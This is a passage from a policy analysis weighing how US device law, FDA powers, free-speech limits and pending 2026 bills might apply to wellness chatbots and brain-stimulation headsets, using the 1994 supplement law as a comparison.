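Congress tried this approach on dietary supplements in 1994. A company may claim that a supplement affects the structure or function of the body, for example by supporting memory, without any FDA review of the claim. In return it must:

- hold evidence that the claim is truthful and not misleading;
- notify the FDA within 30 days of first selling the product with that claim;
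- print a disclaimer saying that the FDA has not evaluated the claim, and that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease.

Sellers of headsets and chatbots print much the same disclaimer voluntarily.

The notification and evidence requirements have worked badly. In 2012 the inspector general of the federal health department examined 127 supplements sold for weight loss or immune support. One in five carried a claim about disease, which the law forbids, and 7% lacked the disclaimer. The companies' evidence mostly fell short of what the FDA recommends. The FDA could not readily tell whether companies had notified it, so the notices were of little use for checking claims.

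Nor has the disclaimer corrected a common misunderstanding. In a 2002 Harris poll, eight years after the law, 59% of American adults believed that a government agency had to approve supplements before companies could sell them. In a 2015 *Health Affairs* review of the research, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that the disclaimers do not reliably communicate what Congress intended. There is no obvious reason to expect wellness buyers to read more carefully than supplement buyers.

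Injury reporting has a better record, although the 1994 law did not require it. In 2001 the inspector general estimated that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the harmful events linked to supplements. A year later it emerged that Metabolife, which sold a weight-loss product containing the stimulant ephedra, had been holding thousands of customer complaints. The FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004, and in 2006 Congress required companies to report serious events within 15 business days. From 2008 to 2011 the FDA received 6,307 reports about supplements, about 71% of them from companies under the new requirement.

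That is about 1,600 reports a year. Government researchers later estimated that supplements cause about 23,000 emergency visits a year, about 2,150 of which lead to hospital admission. Many cases therefore probably still go unreported, but the FDA learns of far more of them than it did before 2006.

The comparison suggests that injury reporting is the part of the supplement law most worth copying and a compulsory disclaimer would add little. Reporting would work better for headsets, where a burn under an electrode has an obvious cause, than for chatbots. The cause of a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is not obvious, and the family may never learn that the person was using one.

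### Relying on other laws

Some people would keep the current definition of a device, for opposite reasons. Reason wants less regulation and compares mental health chatbots to educational ones that licensed professionals help develop. Wexler argued that existing agencies could already deal with bad brain stimulators if they chose to. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, by contrast, is a model law for legislators who think companies have released chatbots with too little oversight. It sets rules for chatbots without banning them or relying on device law.

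Some of these laws apply without anyone having to decide what a product is for. A licensing board can act against a chatbot that claims a medical licence, and a jury can consider whether a design was unreasonably dangerous. Gennari and Palmieri see the European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok's addictive design, and American jury verdicts against Meta over harm to young people, as encouraging signs that regulators and courts are ready to look past a company's stated purpose. These cases are at least as good an argument for leaving device law alone, since none of them involved it.

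The approach has had the most effect on companion personas, where lawsuits and attorneys general have put pressure on Character Technologies. It can also apply to ChatGPT, but usually only after someone has been injured. The agencies have powers over headsets but seldom use them.

Rules for wellness apps often depend on how the apps are advertised. *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026) describes a California bill, SB 903, that would ban companies from advertising chatbots as therapy and set rules for AI in formal health care. The advertising ban would prevent some deception, but a company could comply by editing its website, as Earkick has already done.

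### What each proposal would catch

| Proposal | Headset for focus | Therapy-style wellness app | Companion persona | General assistant | Likely to catch wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present powers | Catches, if a court accepts that focus is a function of the body | Catches some, such as apps that score depression | Misses, unless it poses as a clinician | Probably misses | Apps with crisis detection, if the FDA counts it as evidence |
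| Functional test | Indicators don't apply | Catches | Catches most | Catches, together with its non-medical uses | Friendly chatbots with lonely users |
| Listing | Catches; misses home-built stimulators | Catches, if the law can define therapy-like conversation | Catches, under a definition like California's | Depends on the definition | Low-risk headsets; chatbots for language practice |
| Light duties | Catches | Catches, if Congress acts | Misses, if the duty depends on a wellness claim | Misses, for the same reason | Small makers of harmless products |
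| Other laws | Catches in theory; agencies rarely act | Catches false claims and, in some states, offers of therapy | Catches false licences and some harm to minors | Catches after an injury, if someone sues | Chatbots whose makers add needless crisis referrals to avoid lawsuits |

### What the FDA could do without Congress

The FDA cannot undo the exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software by issuing guidance, but the exclusion does not protect an app whose maker intends it to treat depression. If the FDA could show that intent from an app's design, it could act under its existing powers, one company at a time.

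A functional test goes further because it would also cover companies that sincerely intend only wellness uses, and the United States would need a new statute to cover them.

The FDA would also have a harder time defending its reading of the law in court, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. A court might now decide for itself whether a CBT chatbot is "unrelated" to depression. Companies could win that argument, which would leave the FDA with less room to act than it has now.

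### Free speech

A rule that classifies a chatbot by its conversations comes closer to regulating speech than a rule about advertising claims does. Judge Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is speech at all. If it is, a law that applies only to conversations about sadness regulates speech based on its content, and American courts usually judge such laws strictly. In a 2018 case about clinics for pregnant women, the Supreme Court also declined to recognise professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection.

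Supporters of regulation can reply that the FDA already reviews software that teaches psychological exercises, such as Rejoyn, and that people don't usually consider this censorship. This reply works well for products whose makers claim to treat an illness, but less well for a companion whose maker makes no such claim. Reporting duties raise fewer speech concerns because they require facts about injuries and do not restrict any conversation. A law listing brain stimulators raises almost no speech concerns because it regulates an electric current.

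### The FDA's capacity and people without care

Even supporters of stricter rules doubt that the FDA could apply them. Zuckerman (2025), in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*, said that the agency cannot regulate all AI chatbots or wellness devices, before or after release. She also asked how anyone could run a long trial of a chatbot that changes weekly. She concluded that the FDA needs more experts, because many people will be harmed if it ignores wellness products that vulnerable people use.

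The agency could reduce its workload by starting with the most-used apps or by accepting tests from an outside evaluator. Warning letters are also much cheaper than reviews. But a functional test that covered every chatbot with lonely users would exceed any plausible budget, which is a strong reason to prefer a narrower rule.

Review could also take help away from people who have no other source of it. The Stanford group cites a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 24% had used a large language model for mental health. Dutta Roy cites another in which 92.7% of young users found AI's mental health advice helpful, though Black respondents were significantly less likely to find it helpful. Dutta Roy reports that Slingshot has withdrawn from the United Kingdom, so companies do leave markets when the rules become uncertain or demanding.

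Users who find advice helpful are not necessarily getting better, and their approval is weak evidence that they are. Clark's fictional teenager, for example, would presumably have liked being told that staying in the bedroom for a month was a bold plan. Zuckerman told the committee that a shortage of therapists does not mean that anything is better than nothing. Still, nobody has measured whether people do worse after losing a wellness chatbot, and many would probably switch to a general assistant. These are reasons not to require review of every app, but they are weak reasons not to require injury reporting, which should not drive a serious company out of the market.

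### Safety features and legal certainty

Gennari and Palmieri's first indicator counts safety features as evidence of medical purpose, which discourages companies from adding them. Under this indicator, a chatbot that recognises a reference to self-harm and responds with tailored guidance moves closer to medical status, while one that changes the subject does not. The indicators about foreseeable reliance and vulnerable users reduce this problem, because a company cannot avoid them by making its chatbot less careful.

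In its letter of 19 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked that safeguards alone not make software a device. A legislature or the FDA could remove the problem by writing a rule to that effect. The FDA has already promised companies that it will not infer a new use solely from their knowledge of how doctors use an authorised device, and it could make a similar promise about crisis detection.

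The Chamber's main request is about order. The FDA should first decide whether each software function meets the statutory definition, with all its exclusions, and only then rank its risk on the two axes of the August discussion paper. Under that approach, a wellness chatbot would never reach the risk assessment, however dangerous it turned out to be. The Chamber also asked the agency to:

- write objective criteria for both axes, with worked examples from different areas of medicine;
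- keep the axes from becoming a new classification system or an automatic trigger for a particular kind of review;
- judge tools for patients by how an answer leads to a medical decision, and not presume that they are riskier;
- count the harm of sending people to a doctor needlessly as well as the harm of failing to send them.

The Chamber represents device makers, AI developers and healthcare systems, among others, and its members would gain from most of these proposals. But worked examples would also help users and small companies that cannot afford a regulatory lawyer.

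The Chamber's most interesting argument is that if a small difference in how a company describes a device leads to a very different burden, companies will design around the boundary instead of the risk. It was discussing categories within device law, but the argument applies better to the boundary of device law, where a company can go from needing clinical trials to having no duties by deleting "depression" from its website. The Chamber's reasoning therefore supports light duties for wellness products, which would reduce that difference in burden, though the Chamber did not draw this conclusion.

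Legal certainty is the best argument for the present system. Gennari and Palmieri concede that relying on the maker's stated purpose gives companies clarity, and a company cannot fully predict how people will use a chatbot. But the FDA already claims the right to look past a label and does so unpredictably, as WHOOP found. A list of products gives the most certainty, and a functional test with unweighted indicators gives the least. Regulators could make a functional test more predictable by basing it on features that a company controls, such as giving users a clinical depression score, offering a structured course of treatment or presenting a persona as a clinician.

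### Measures pending in December 2026

None of the leading federal chatbot bills, including the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and the CHATBOT Act, is about device law, so they belong with the proposals to rely on other laws. None had become law by August. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that Congress should not decide for every family how to handle AI.

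Lawmakers added other proposals in July. *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (IANS, 2026) reported on a bill that would stop companies from offering minors chatbot features designed to foster emotional dependence or compulsive use. *Proposal Aims to Prevent Children From Using AI As a Therapist* (Arcand, 2026) covered a plan linked to Senator Rick Scott. Both proposals draw on the functional test, since they depend on what a chatbot does or how children use it, but they apply only to minors. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

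The AMA's requests come closest to a functional test for adults. The AMA made them in letters to three congressional caucuses, which are groups of members with a shared interest and cannot pass a bill out of committee.

The FDA's only formal step is the discussion paper of August 2026, which covers only products that are already devices. In an FDA press release, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas presented the paper as part of American leadership on AI in medicine. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it would inform future guidance, but no draft guidance appears to have followed by early December.

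States are moving faster. The tracker by Gluck and Fryc now counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 states in 2026. Many would require disclosures or protect minors, but none can change the federal definition of a device.
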